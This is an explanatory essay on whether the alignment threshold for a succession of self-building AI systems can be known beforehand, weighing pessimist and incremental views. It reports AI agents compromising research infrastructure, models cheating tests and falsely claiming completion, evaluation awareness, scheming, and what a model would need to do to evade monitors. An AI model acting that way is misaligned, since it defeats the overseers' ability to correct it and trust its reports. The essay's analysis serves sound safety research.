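# Can we know in advance how aligned an AI must be for its successors to stay aligned?

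## What the threshold is and what knowing it in advance would mean

AI alignment is the extent to which an AI system's goals and behavior match what its overseers intend. Until recently, human overseers wrote the training code, chose the data, ran the tests and decided what counted as a fault. AI companies now give a growing part of that work to their existing AI systems. If they continue, a future system's alignment will depend less on its human developers and more on the AI system that built it, including how well aligned that system was.

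Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good's condition, which Scribner (2026) quotes in *What "RSI" means*, was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". We don't yet know how docile is enough, or whether anyone can find out before relying on the machine.

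The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, which in its full sense means that an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human help. Questions about alignment arise well before that point, so a looser term is useful. A *succession* is a sequence of AI systems in which each does much of the work of designing, training and checking the next. A *generation* is one system in the sequence, and *starting alignment* is the alignment of the first.

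### How much of the work AI systems already do

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two shares may not be comparable, because Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing (Infobae, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). The share of code an assistant writes is also a rough guide to who is building a system, because an assistant can write nearly all of a program that somebody else designed.

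The degree of supervision is more telling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, grades AI involvement in a task from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL4 an AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By Anthropic's own reckoning Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

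OpenAI measures running time instead. It reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) for every day of human work. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. People also still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

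METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the company's models had been gaining on benchmarks since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other researchers cannot fully test that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid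 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Succession has therefore partly begun. AI systems do much of the work of building their successors and some of the work of checking them, while people make most of the decisions. Anthropic, for example, lists automated evaluations and safety audits among Claude's tasks.

### The basin and its edge

An AI that builds its successor can make alignment worse through *leakage*, which is misaligned behaviour that a well-meaning developer, human or AI, accidentally puts into the next generation. Training data is one route, and Scribner mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another that way. The AI can also make alignment better by noticing faults, including its own, and repairing them in the next system. If repair outpaces leakage, alignment errors shrink from one generation to the next, and the succession is *self-correcting*.

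Anthropic thinks its models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that humans have not. It also thinks the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as these models build their successors, until people lose control.

In mathematics, a *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end state. A marble that starts anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, but one that starts just outside the rim rolls away. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI. He argued that a *corrigible* system, one disposed to accept and help with correction by its overseers, would prefer to build successors closer to what those overseers want. Jeremy Gillen quotes Christiano's argument in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critique of the idea.

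The *threshold* is the lowest starting alignment from which succession is self-correcting. *Basin width* is how far a first system can be from full alignment and still have successors that improve.

### A toy rule

A small calculation shows why the threshold is hard to see from close by. Score each system's error of alignment from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (not aligned at all), and suppose that each generation passes on error by the rule

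next error = (error)² / 0.20

The rule is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured such a number for any AI system, and real alignment may not fit on a single scale. But the square has a plausible interpretation. A flaw survives into the next generation only if the builder both introduces it and fails to catch it, and a worse-aligned builder is more likely to do each.

Under this rule the threshold is an error of 0.20. A system exactly there produces a successor with the same error. Two first systems on either side of it, at 0.18 and 0.22, have these descendants:

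| Generation | Starting at 0.18 | Starting at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| First successor | 0.162 | 0.242 |
| Second successor | 0.131 | 0.293 |
| Third successor | 0.086 | 0.429 |
| Fourth successor | 0.037 | 0.919 |

Expressing each error as a fraction of the threshold simplifies the arithmetic. The two systems then start at 0.9 and 1.1, and each generation squares the fraction. Squaring shrinks numbers below one and increases those above it, so the two fractions move away from one, by a larger proportion each generation. The first systems' errors differ by only 0.04 in the original units, but by the fourth successor, the error in the line that started above the threshold is about 25 times the error in the other.

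Suppose developers have a test that measures the error to within 0.05. A reading of 0.20 fits any true value between 0.15 and 0.25, so the test cannot tell the two first systems apart. Waiting a generation hardly helps, because the first step changes the error by only about 0.02, down in one case and up in the other, while two readings of an unchanged system could differ by as much as 0.10. In the bad case, the error doesn't rise by more than 0.10 until the third successor, and the fourth has an error of 0.919. Repeating the test would make the reading more precise if its mistakes were random, but not if it missed the same kind of fault every time.

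Developers who knew the form of the rule could calculate the threshold from the first step by squaring the first error and dividing by the second, which gives 0.18² / 0.162 = 0.20. But if each reading were wrong by up to 0.05, the same calculation could give anything from 0.08 to 0.47. And in practice, nobody would tell them the form of the rule.

### Handoff

The threshold would matter much less if people could always repair the next system. *Handoff* is the stage at which humans can no longer check or reverse the work AI systems do on their successors.

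Handoff can happen without full automation, and it may have no exact date. Conitzer considers a process in which AI does all the work and humans only approve the steps. At some point the humans may have trouble understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who finds it hard to go against an opaque system that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Handoff would then have happened in substance, even though a human would still be in the loop and the process could count as AL4 on Epoch's scale.

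Human checking is already limited in places. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, and Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. One of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, according to Mint. People can still stop the work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later resumed some work under stronger controls. Handoff would remove both a developer's ability to stop the work and its ability to notice when there is something to stop.

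The stage also matters because, before handoff, a succession's record reflects human repairs as well as the AI's own. Suppose that in the toy rule human reviewers reduce the error by a further 0.03 in each generation. A first system with an error of 0.22 then has a successor at 0.212, whereas the AI alone would have produced one at 0.242. The falling error would reassure a developer watching the trend. But if handoff happens at that point, the error rises to 0.225, 0.252 and 0.319 over the next three generations. Falling error before handoff is evidence about humans and AI together, and developers can use it to judge the AI alone only if they can separate the two contributions.

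Conitzer reaches a related conclusion about the popular plan to have AI systems take over alignment research. He argues that fully automating this research is close to a contradiction in terms, because creating the AI that will do it is itself the last piece of alignment work humans do.

### What one might know, and by when

Someone who asks whether a system is aligned enough could want to know where the threshold lies, where the system stands, or whether errors are shrinking now. In the toy rule, the threshold is 0.20, the system stands at 0.18 or 0.22, and the direction of the next step shows whether errors are shrinking.

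Knowing the threshold is useful only if developers also know the system's position, just as a bridge's load limit is useful only to a driver who knows the truck's weight. Neither value has to be exact. If developers knew that the threshold was 0.20 and had a test accurate to within 0.05, a reading of 0.14 would show that the system was below the threshold. A reading of 0.18 would be inconclusive, because the true value could be as high as 0.23.

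Developers might not need either number if they can measure the trend. With a fixed threshold and no human help, errors shrink if and only if a system is inside the basin, so it would be enough to know reliably whether they are shrinking. A test that always reads 0.05 too low would still measure the change between generations correctly, even though it gets the position wrong. The trend is less useful if the threshold moves as systems become more capable, because errors can then be shrinking today in a succession that will later leave the basin. The trend is also not easy to measure. Anthropic concedes that developers may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to understand "which trendline we are actually on".

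Knowledge about the threshold would be most useful at the earliest deadline, before training, when developers are still deciding whether to create a system that will do most of the work on its successor. That is also when they have the least evidence. The system does not exist yet, so nobody can measure where it stands relative to the threshold, and it has no successors to show a trend. Developers would have to rely on theory about where thresholds lie and on evidence from earlier, weaker systems.

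Before handoff, developers have the system itself and can test it, examine its internals, let it build a successor under supervision and compare the two, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The hope that alignment will improve over generations depends mainly on this deadline, because this is when developers decide whether to rely on the system.

The last deadline is the moment before harm becomes irreversible. It may come after handoff, if people can no longer repair the systems but can still see that later generations are getting worse and limit the damage, such as by cutting off computing power. It may also come before handoff, since a single badly aligned system could do permanent damage while humans were still checking every successor. Evidence is most plentiful by then, but the systems producing it could already be causing the harm.

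The main positions differ on which of these facts can be known, and how soon. Gillen argues that nobody can know beforehand that a system is aligned enough, because testing and repair remove the faults developers can see and leave those that would appear only under later conditions. Others hold that evidence gathered along the way is enough, because developers who keep finding and fixing faults while their systems remain corrigible can stay inside the basin without locating its edge. A third view is that there is no single threshold to know, because alignment consists of several properties, and successive systems could correct some of them while losing others.

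## The case that it cannot be known beforehand

Some researchers think developers will learn whether a first system was aligned enough only after they have staked everything on it. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* MIRI keeps online in a lightly edited copy. Put together from what he, his co-author Nate Soares and Jeremy Gillen have written, the argument has four premises:

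1. Nobody can read a system's internals well enough to see what it will do under new conditions. In Yudkowsky's words, "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices".
2. Tests cannot reach the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reproduces, say developers must align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without ever thoroughly testing their techniques "in the real conditions that matter".
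3. No theory lets anyone work out, from behaviour in tests, how the system will behave in those conditions. Gillen writes that developers "still lack the theoretical modelling" of the change, even with an AI to help them.
4. The first failure at scale may be the last. Once developers run sufficiently powerful systems, Yudkowsky writes, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

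If nobody can read, test or calculate what a system will do after conditions change, nobody can know beforehand that it is aligned enough. Engineers often work without that kind of knowledge, because they can watch a design fail and build a better one. But this argument assumes a last failure, after which nobody could build a better system.

### A ship tested only on a lake

Gillen develops the part of the argument about tests and theory in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He imagines someone building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder has almost unlimited money and labour but can test only on a lake, and must then tell a customer that the ship will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear.

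In lake tests, the first ships leak, drag or handle badly under certain loads. The builder fixes these faults, and before long the ship passes every test. Most of the difficulty remains, because it comes from the differences between the lake and the ocean. A storm strains the whole structure more than any lake test can. The builder can estimate the worst waves, work out how strong each part has to be, and test the parts one at a time. The builder also needs similar estimates for salt, sea life and careless crews. Gillen thinks a careful builder would succeed, but one who repaired only the faults found on the lake would fail, and one who made blind changes until each fault went away wouldn't have "the faintest hope".

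Developers likewise test an AI system when it controls little, has learned little since training, and has not thought about improving itself. The storm corresponds to the same system after it has helped run ten large research projects, designed changes to itself that engineers approved, and thought hard about why it does what it does. The first system in a succession would change in this way while it built its successors.

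Developers improve a system through a feedback loop, in which they notice a fault, work out its cause and design a fix. Gillen argues that this loop eventually "runs out of fuel" because the developers have fixed every fault they can see, although the system may still have faults that will appear only after the change of conditions. In Gillen's view, machine learning makes this worse because the easiest fix is to train against examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour disappears, but the developers can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. If they only taught it to pass, they have also destroyed the evidence that something was wrong.

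He illustrates the hidden faults with three kinds of people, in whom an observer would have seen little wrong beforehand. One may have a desire they never think about until they have a chance to satisfy it. Another may behave well out of habits learned from parents and teachers, then drop those habits after examining them. A third may act to please an imagined mentor but consult the mentor only on matters where the mentor knows more, so the mentor's influence fades as the person learns.

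The toy rule from the previous section shows how such faults would affect a developer's measurements. Suppose a system has an error of 0.40, of which tests can detect 0.15. Patching removes the detectable part, so the tests read zero. The true error is still 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.20, so the succession will get worse. If the hidden part were 0.15 instead, the tests would also read zero, but the succession would correct itself. The trend would also mislead, because the reading stays at zero whatever the hidden error does.

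The example also fits Gillen's concession that every fault caught and patched improves the odds on the margin, since patching reduced the error by more than a third. But he objects that the benefit levels off quickly, so developers have to estimate how much risk remains at that point before deciding to go on. He does this by taking a hypothetical design for an intelligence and listing the changes that would pass every available test and still produce bad behaviour later. After doing this for several designs, he concluded that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail". This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he admits that looking for flaws can inflate it by turning up very implausible ones.

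### Going slowly, and other replies to Gillen

Gillen doubts that slow adversarial training would help developers either find faults or fix them. In this approach, developers keep searching for situations that provoke bad behaviour, and keep training against it, while the system takes on more and more research. Conditions would then change gradually, and developers could fix problems as they arose. But a system good enough to do research at an above-human level may know when it is being tested, and if it discovers that it would rather not be corrected, it can pass anyway. The developers' repairs would also still be training examples, which may only hide the fault. Gillen has a similar doubt about looking for problems in a model's written reasoning, because a system may have no thoughts about a conflict it has not yet met.

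One commenter on the essay asked why there could be no middle ground, where a system begins to meet new conditions, notices something its developers did not intend and tells them. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought most such changes too abrupt, since a person who realises that a habit works against them stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit they no longer endorse, and that people who lose their religion tend to lose it in stages, with narrow doubts well before the break. Gillen called this a decent analogy, with the developers in the position of a pastor, who sometimes catches the doubts in time. He added that a stage can also be a slow build-up that the person never acknowledges, followed by a crisis. How much warning developers would get therefore depends on how AI systems change their minds, and the essay's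 only evidence on that is analogies with people.

Another reader proposed taking the ship on a short trip to sea on a calm day, then carefully checking the sensor readings. The same reader argued that a nearly aligned AI would do more of the alignment work as it became more capable, so progress could continue past the point where humans alone would get stuck. Humans and AI together would only need to make progress on average. Gillen answered that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe settings takes more theoretical competence than the field has, and that he is concerned about people's ability to correct course, however much labour is available. A third commenter, who shares Gillen's pessimism, suggested that others might not share it because they think the ocean may be only somewhat rougher than the lake, in which case a ship twice as strong would be enough.

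The most damaging reply came from a commenter, who pointed out that a long list of events that could expose a hidden fault does not show that the fault exists. To show that, Gillen needs a long list of ways a system could be misaligned and still pass its tests. He agreed that his argument requires both, and said the existence of such faults was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because many designs would pass the same tests and only some would stay corrigible. But this does not establish how likely training is to produce the designs that wouldn't. Any hull will break in a strong enough storm, but a system that wanted above all to remain correctable might have no equivalent weakness, and Gillen's analogy cannot settle whether training produces such systems.

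### The first critical try

Gillen's shipbuilder could lose a ship and build another. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers will not have that chance, because they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. He grants that they can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but they could not learn from a failure on the critical try because no one would survive it.

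The argument depends on the difference between two *capability regimes*, or ranges of abilities and opportunities that a system can have. Developers have to train a system and observe its behaviour in a regime where a misaligned system could do little harm, but its alignment has to hold in a regime where it could do a great deal. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in the second regime. For instance, a system cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it expects to succeed. He also expects many problems to appear together if capabilities rise quickly. His example is human evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants in a world without contraception. Technology then changed within a short time, and people's behaviour no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

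Developers could try to produce the late problems in a laboratory before they arise on their own. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if developers forecast all the dangerous problems, reproduced them at a safe level, and found solutions that still worked on the real versions.

He writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The claim that it cannot be known beforehand is therefore about present methods and the time available, not about what is possible in principle. It would stop being true if the science matured before developers reached the critical try.

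In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument as a gap between Before, when developers can observe their failures, and After, when a superintelligence could kill them if it preferred to. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. The reviewer also thinks experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold past which everything is lost. The complaint about one-sided examples is fair, because a collection of accidents doesn't show how often such projects fail. The appeal to experience is weaker, because climbers who have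 not reached the top would have had the same uneventful climb whether or not the top rung explodes.

A later essay in the same vein, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes how NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander. Engineers had designed the lander to accept software updates from Earth so that they could repair faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. Corrigibility plays the same role in a succession of AIs as the antenna did on Viking 1. It lets people fix other faults, but they may be unable to fix a fault in corrigibility itself.

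One commenter on that essay replied that the optimists it criticizes mostly accept that there will be a first critical try. They disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply, which is a question of degree that no one can answer by historical analogy. The commenter also noted that if developers plan to hand safety work over to AI, several moments could count as the first try. One might be the handoff, when the AI is still near human level, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, guessed that three years of working with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Gillen would dispute this, since he thinks a slow approach with a bad feedback loop is just as dangerous as a fast one.

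### Leaving the problem to the AI

The hope behind succession is that AI systems will supply the missing theory. In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, Michael Dickens (2025) thinks people can see that this is a bad plan without knowing the technical details. He argues that AI companies don't know how hard alignment is, only that it is too hard for them to expect to solve it themselves. They plan to use a method nobody has used before, and failure would be catastrophic. He compares them to a space agency that has wooden rockets and no metalworking, but reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak.

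Dickens offers a rule for being cautious, but he does not show that the plan will fail, and his maxim that a problem of unknown difficulty is "harder than you think" is not always true. The method has also been tested more since he wrote. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI researchers reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. But his comparison with maple and oak could still apply, given the paper's stated limitations: the gains may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the experimenters did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

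Conitzer saw how little agreement there is about what would make the plan acceptable. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list specific, achievable conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions, but their conditions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities, to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

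Conitzer thinks the members diverged because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world. Others pictured an AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow, or one that conceives of the world in ways people cannot understand. Their disagreement suggests that experts could not yet say what "aligned enough" would have to cover, which they would need to settle before anyone could measure it, though a single group of sceptics cannot show that good conditions don't exist.

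He also claims that once people have started the process and will take no further part in it, the initial system, including any automated alignment research it carries out, is either successfully aligned with humanity or not. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate humans faithfully and so in effect keep consulting them, but says this is not currently feasible.

This is compatible with the idea of a basin if "aligned" means "inside the basin". In the toy rule, once people have stepped back, the first system's error alone determines the outcome. If chance plays a part in each generation, that error determines only the odds. Either way, later generations cannot use human corrections that the process has no way to receive. A wide basin would make the first system more likely to start inside it, but people would still have to judge whether it had before they stepped back.

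### Judging alignment work that AI has done

To make that judgement, developers would probably rely on evidence that AI systems had helped to produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong with such evidence even without sabotage. In its scenario, the AI systems doing the research are not *scheming*, that is, they are not pursuing a hidden objective. Each generation helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If the next generation will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough.

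Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how far the results of a test on a weak model apply to a strong one. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers start with a 50% probability that the next system is scheming, then read ten research papers, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. Developers who treated the papers as independent would then underestimate the probability by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were sound.

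Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI researchers to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems that share weights and training data are also more likely to make the same errors, and they can produce more work than people can check. They may also make errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model taking it.

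Current systems produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29%. People caught those cases, and the tasks had a known answer. The paper's main prediction is that similar errors will survive careful review when nobody knows the answer. That is inherently harder to confirm.

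Other sciences have recovered from long periods of error by testing ideas until the bad ones failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. They do not conclude that automated alignment research is hopeless. AI systems might learn to do the hard research tasks by training on easier ones, or people might break the hard tasks into parts they can judge. Neither method is ready, but researchers can test both. For example, they could give non-experts a problem that only experts can judge, provide AI help, and see how often the non-experts reach the right answer.

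### Which premises could turn out false

The premise about internals describes the current state of the science, and it would become false if researchers could read a system's beliefs and desires and verify that these were the real ones. Gillen would need at least that to be optimistic. The premise about theory could also become false, as Yudkowsky concedes with his imaginary textbook.

The premise about tests is partly true by definition, since a test that is safe whatever the system does gives it no opportunity to do catastrophic harm. Whether systems behave differently once they have that opportunity is an empirical question, and developers can already study a milder version of it by checking whether tests of one generation predicted the behaviour of the next.

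Whether the first failure at scale would be the last is an empirical question. It depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive, whether misaligned systems fail in small ways first, and whether people could still withdraw a bad generation. The claim that people cannot reliably judge alignment work done by AI is also empirical. Conitzer's either-or claim is not empirical, because it follows almost entirely from the assumption that people are no longer involved in the process.

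These premises support the conclusion in different ways. Reading internals, testing and calculating are alternative ways to know, so the pessimists would be refuted if any one of them worked well enough. If the pessimists were wrong only about the last failure, developers still could not know beforehand whether a system was aligned enough, but they could safely find out by trying.

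## The case that evidence along the way is enough

Several leading alignment researchers at AI companies accept that they cannot prove beforehand that a system is aligned enough, but they think they can manage without proof if each generation is better than the last and they keep fixing the faults they find. Much of their optimism comes from Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. Gillen calls its central idea a "misleading gloss" on testing and repair, but he agrees that the idea motivates much of the field's practical work.

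### A rough start

Christiano considers an AI that has a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences and builds another AI. Most agents would want a successor that shares their own preferences, so the successor would inherit the mistake and might add new ones. A corrigible agent would want a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. Although it doesn't know exactly what these are, it knows that the overseer would like its approximation to get better. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes and examines the passage, which concludes that a whole range of nearby starting points therefore leads in the same direction.

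Suppose an AI that drafts letters wrongly believes that its employer likes formal prose. If it values formality for its own sake, it will build a successor that also writes formally. But if it wants to write whatever the employer likes, it will build a successor that corrects the mistake by asking the employer.

The second AI does not need to know much about what people want. Christiano thinks an AI can easily predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to, and that this gets easier as systems become more capable. He compares a succession of corrigible AIs to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small errors do little harm. He admits that some small changes could still make an AI lose its corrigibility, and that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar conditions.

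If the basin is wide, developers don't need to know exactly where it ends. Suppose they know only that the threshold error is between 0.40 and 0.80, and their test, accurate to within 0.05, measures an error of 0.20. The true error is at most 0.25, so the system is inside the basin wherever the threshold falls in that range. If the threshold were between 0.04 and 0.08, even a measurement of zero would not be enough, because the true error could be 0.05. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect a basin but no estimate of its width.

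*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the different problem that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They might be attached to a passing ideology, for instance, or prefer advisers who never contradict them. A corrigible AI would then get steadily better at serving preferences that the overseers might reject if they thought harder. Christiano's claim about successors could still be true, but people would gain less from it.

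### What an AI would need to know and want

In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley (2024) tried to estimate the basin's size by working out what would lead an AI to help correct itself, and he set three requirements.

The AI must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and it must stay willing after many changes. This is hard because any consistent ranking comes out best when judged by its own standard, so the AI will always reject a proposed replacement if it judges by its present ranking and always accept it if it judges by the replacement. It has to recognise that neither result is informative and look instead for evidence about which ranking is closer to what its makers wanted.

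The changes must also be aimed at what people want. The AI has to understand that people want it to be aligned, which Dearnaley thinks is fairly obvious, and it has to care, which requires it to be roughly aligned already. His main worry is self-interest, which a model can pick up from text written by humans. An AI that cared mostly about its makers' wishes would regard a little self-interest as a defect and let them remove it. A very selfish AI might follow the same reasoning and refuse. The point between them where the two motives balance is part of the basin's edge. Dearnaley argues that an AI with only a small amount of self-interest would still be inside the basin, but he hasn't measured where the edge is.

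Finally, repeated changes must add up to progress without taking the AI out of the basin along the way. That requires difficult research on both human values and AI engineering, so the AI and the people working with it must be capable enough to do it.

Developers can check the AI's understanding by asking it questions. Dearnaley informally tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 could explain why selfishness makes sense in a living thing and is a fault in a built one, but it missed the point that the answer is always no under the old ranking and always yes under the new one. Dearnaley judged the model close to the basin but perhaps not quite inside it.

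Such a quiz cannot show that an AI cares, since a con artist also understands what people want. One commenter made this objection, imagining an AI that realises its makers gave it the wrong goal and concludes "too bad for them!" Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system to act consistently on what it knows. He proposed keeping the AI in a sealed environment and seeing whether it lets people reduce its self-interest. Developers could run a test like that today, but the result would be convincing only if the AI did not realise it was being tested.

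Research ability is the easiest thing to check, and AI systems already do much of the necessary work under supervision. To learn whether repeated changes add up to progress, developers have to make some changes and measure the results.

### Following the change instead of the threshold

The incremental argument works the same way. Developers build a system slightly more capable than the last one and compare the alignment of the two. If the alignment error has shrunk, they give the new system a little more of the work and repeat. If it has grown, they stop and find out why.

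As in the toy rule, whether errors shrink or grow shows which side of the threshold a system is on, so developers don't need to know where the threshold is. They also don't need to know that the rule involves a square, because any rule in which errors below some point shrink and errors above it grow would give them the same information.

The procedure can also work when the threshold moves slowly as systems become more capable. Suppose the first system has an error of 0.18 and its successor has an error of 0.162, but the successor's greater capability lowers the threshold by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18. The successor is still inside the basin, and if the threshold keeps falling by 10% a generation, errors will keep shrinking by 10% too.

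Now suppose the threshold falls by 25%, to 0.15. The successor is outside the basin, although its error is smaller than its predecessor's, and the system it builds will have an error of about 0.175. Developers see the rise only after that system exists, one generation too late to prevent it. If they can still withdraw the system, they have lost little, since its error is no larger than the first system's, but after handoff the same warning could be useless.

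Being just inside the basin may not be enough. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, Redwood Research, 2026) describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems build successors that are more aligned, wise and competent than they are. Wisdom and competence are included because a well-meaning AI could still make a catastrophic decision. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect rival AI projects and other dangers to put the systems under time pressure, so alignment would have to improve quickly as well as steadily. Under the toy rule, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the starting point. A line that starts just inside the basin, with an error of 0.199, still has an error of 0.105 after seven generations, whereas a line that starts at 0.10 reaches 0.05 after one.

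Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, though it may be very hard to get into. They tentatively estimate that, given a good start, the AIs would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead. This estimate is a judgement that largely sets aside the possibility that the first systems are scheming.

The incremental argument therefore assumes that the measured change matches the true change, and that the next step is enough like the last one for the trend to continue.

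### Whether developers can measure the change

A test that misses some faults can still show whether error is rising or falling, but only if it finds about the same share of faults in each generation. Suppose the true error rises from 0.22 to 0.242 while the share that tests detect falls from 80% to 70%. The measured error then falls from 0.176 to 0.169, and developers conclude that alignment is improving.

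In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues that the company has measured a real improvement in its models' alignment. In its automated audits, one AI puts the model being tested in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released that May, and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

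Newer models might score better only because they are better at recognising tests, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's researchers estimated its effect by examining the models' internals. They also removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its scores should have got worse, although other training changes may have helped to improve them. Leike concludes that evaluation awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the progress.

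This is good evidence that alignment can improve from one generation to the next while people direct the repairs. It is much weaker evidence of what the models would do for their successors without human help.

Leike has also given a more general reason to trust measurement. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. If so, people could check research they could not have done themselves. By 2026 he was reporting little progress, despite months of effort, on supervising hard tasks that have no clear standard of success. But he thinks researchers can avoid much of that difficulty by automating the parts of alignment research where they can measure progress.

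His colleague Sam Bowman (2025), in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, proposes relying on many measurements at once. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using methods that fail in different ways. When a method found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Bowman does not expect researchers to have a theory in time that predicts whether a given attempt will succeed. He expects that a fairly small number of attempts will produce a model that shows no warning signs, and he thinks such a model would very probably be aligned.

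Bowman bases this on how much a misaligned model would have to do to get past the checks. It would need to keep any sign of harmful intent out of both its written reasoning and the parts of its internals that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many fake ones while people spot-checked its work. He thinks no system at about the level of a human expert could defeat half a dozen well-made checks together.

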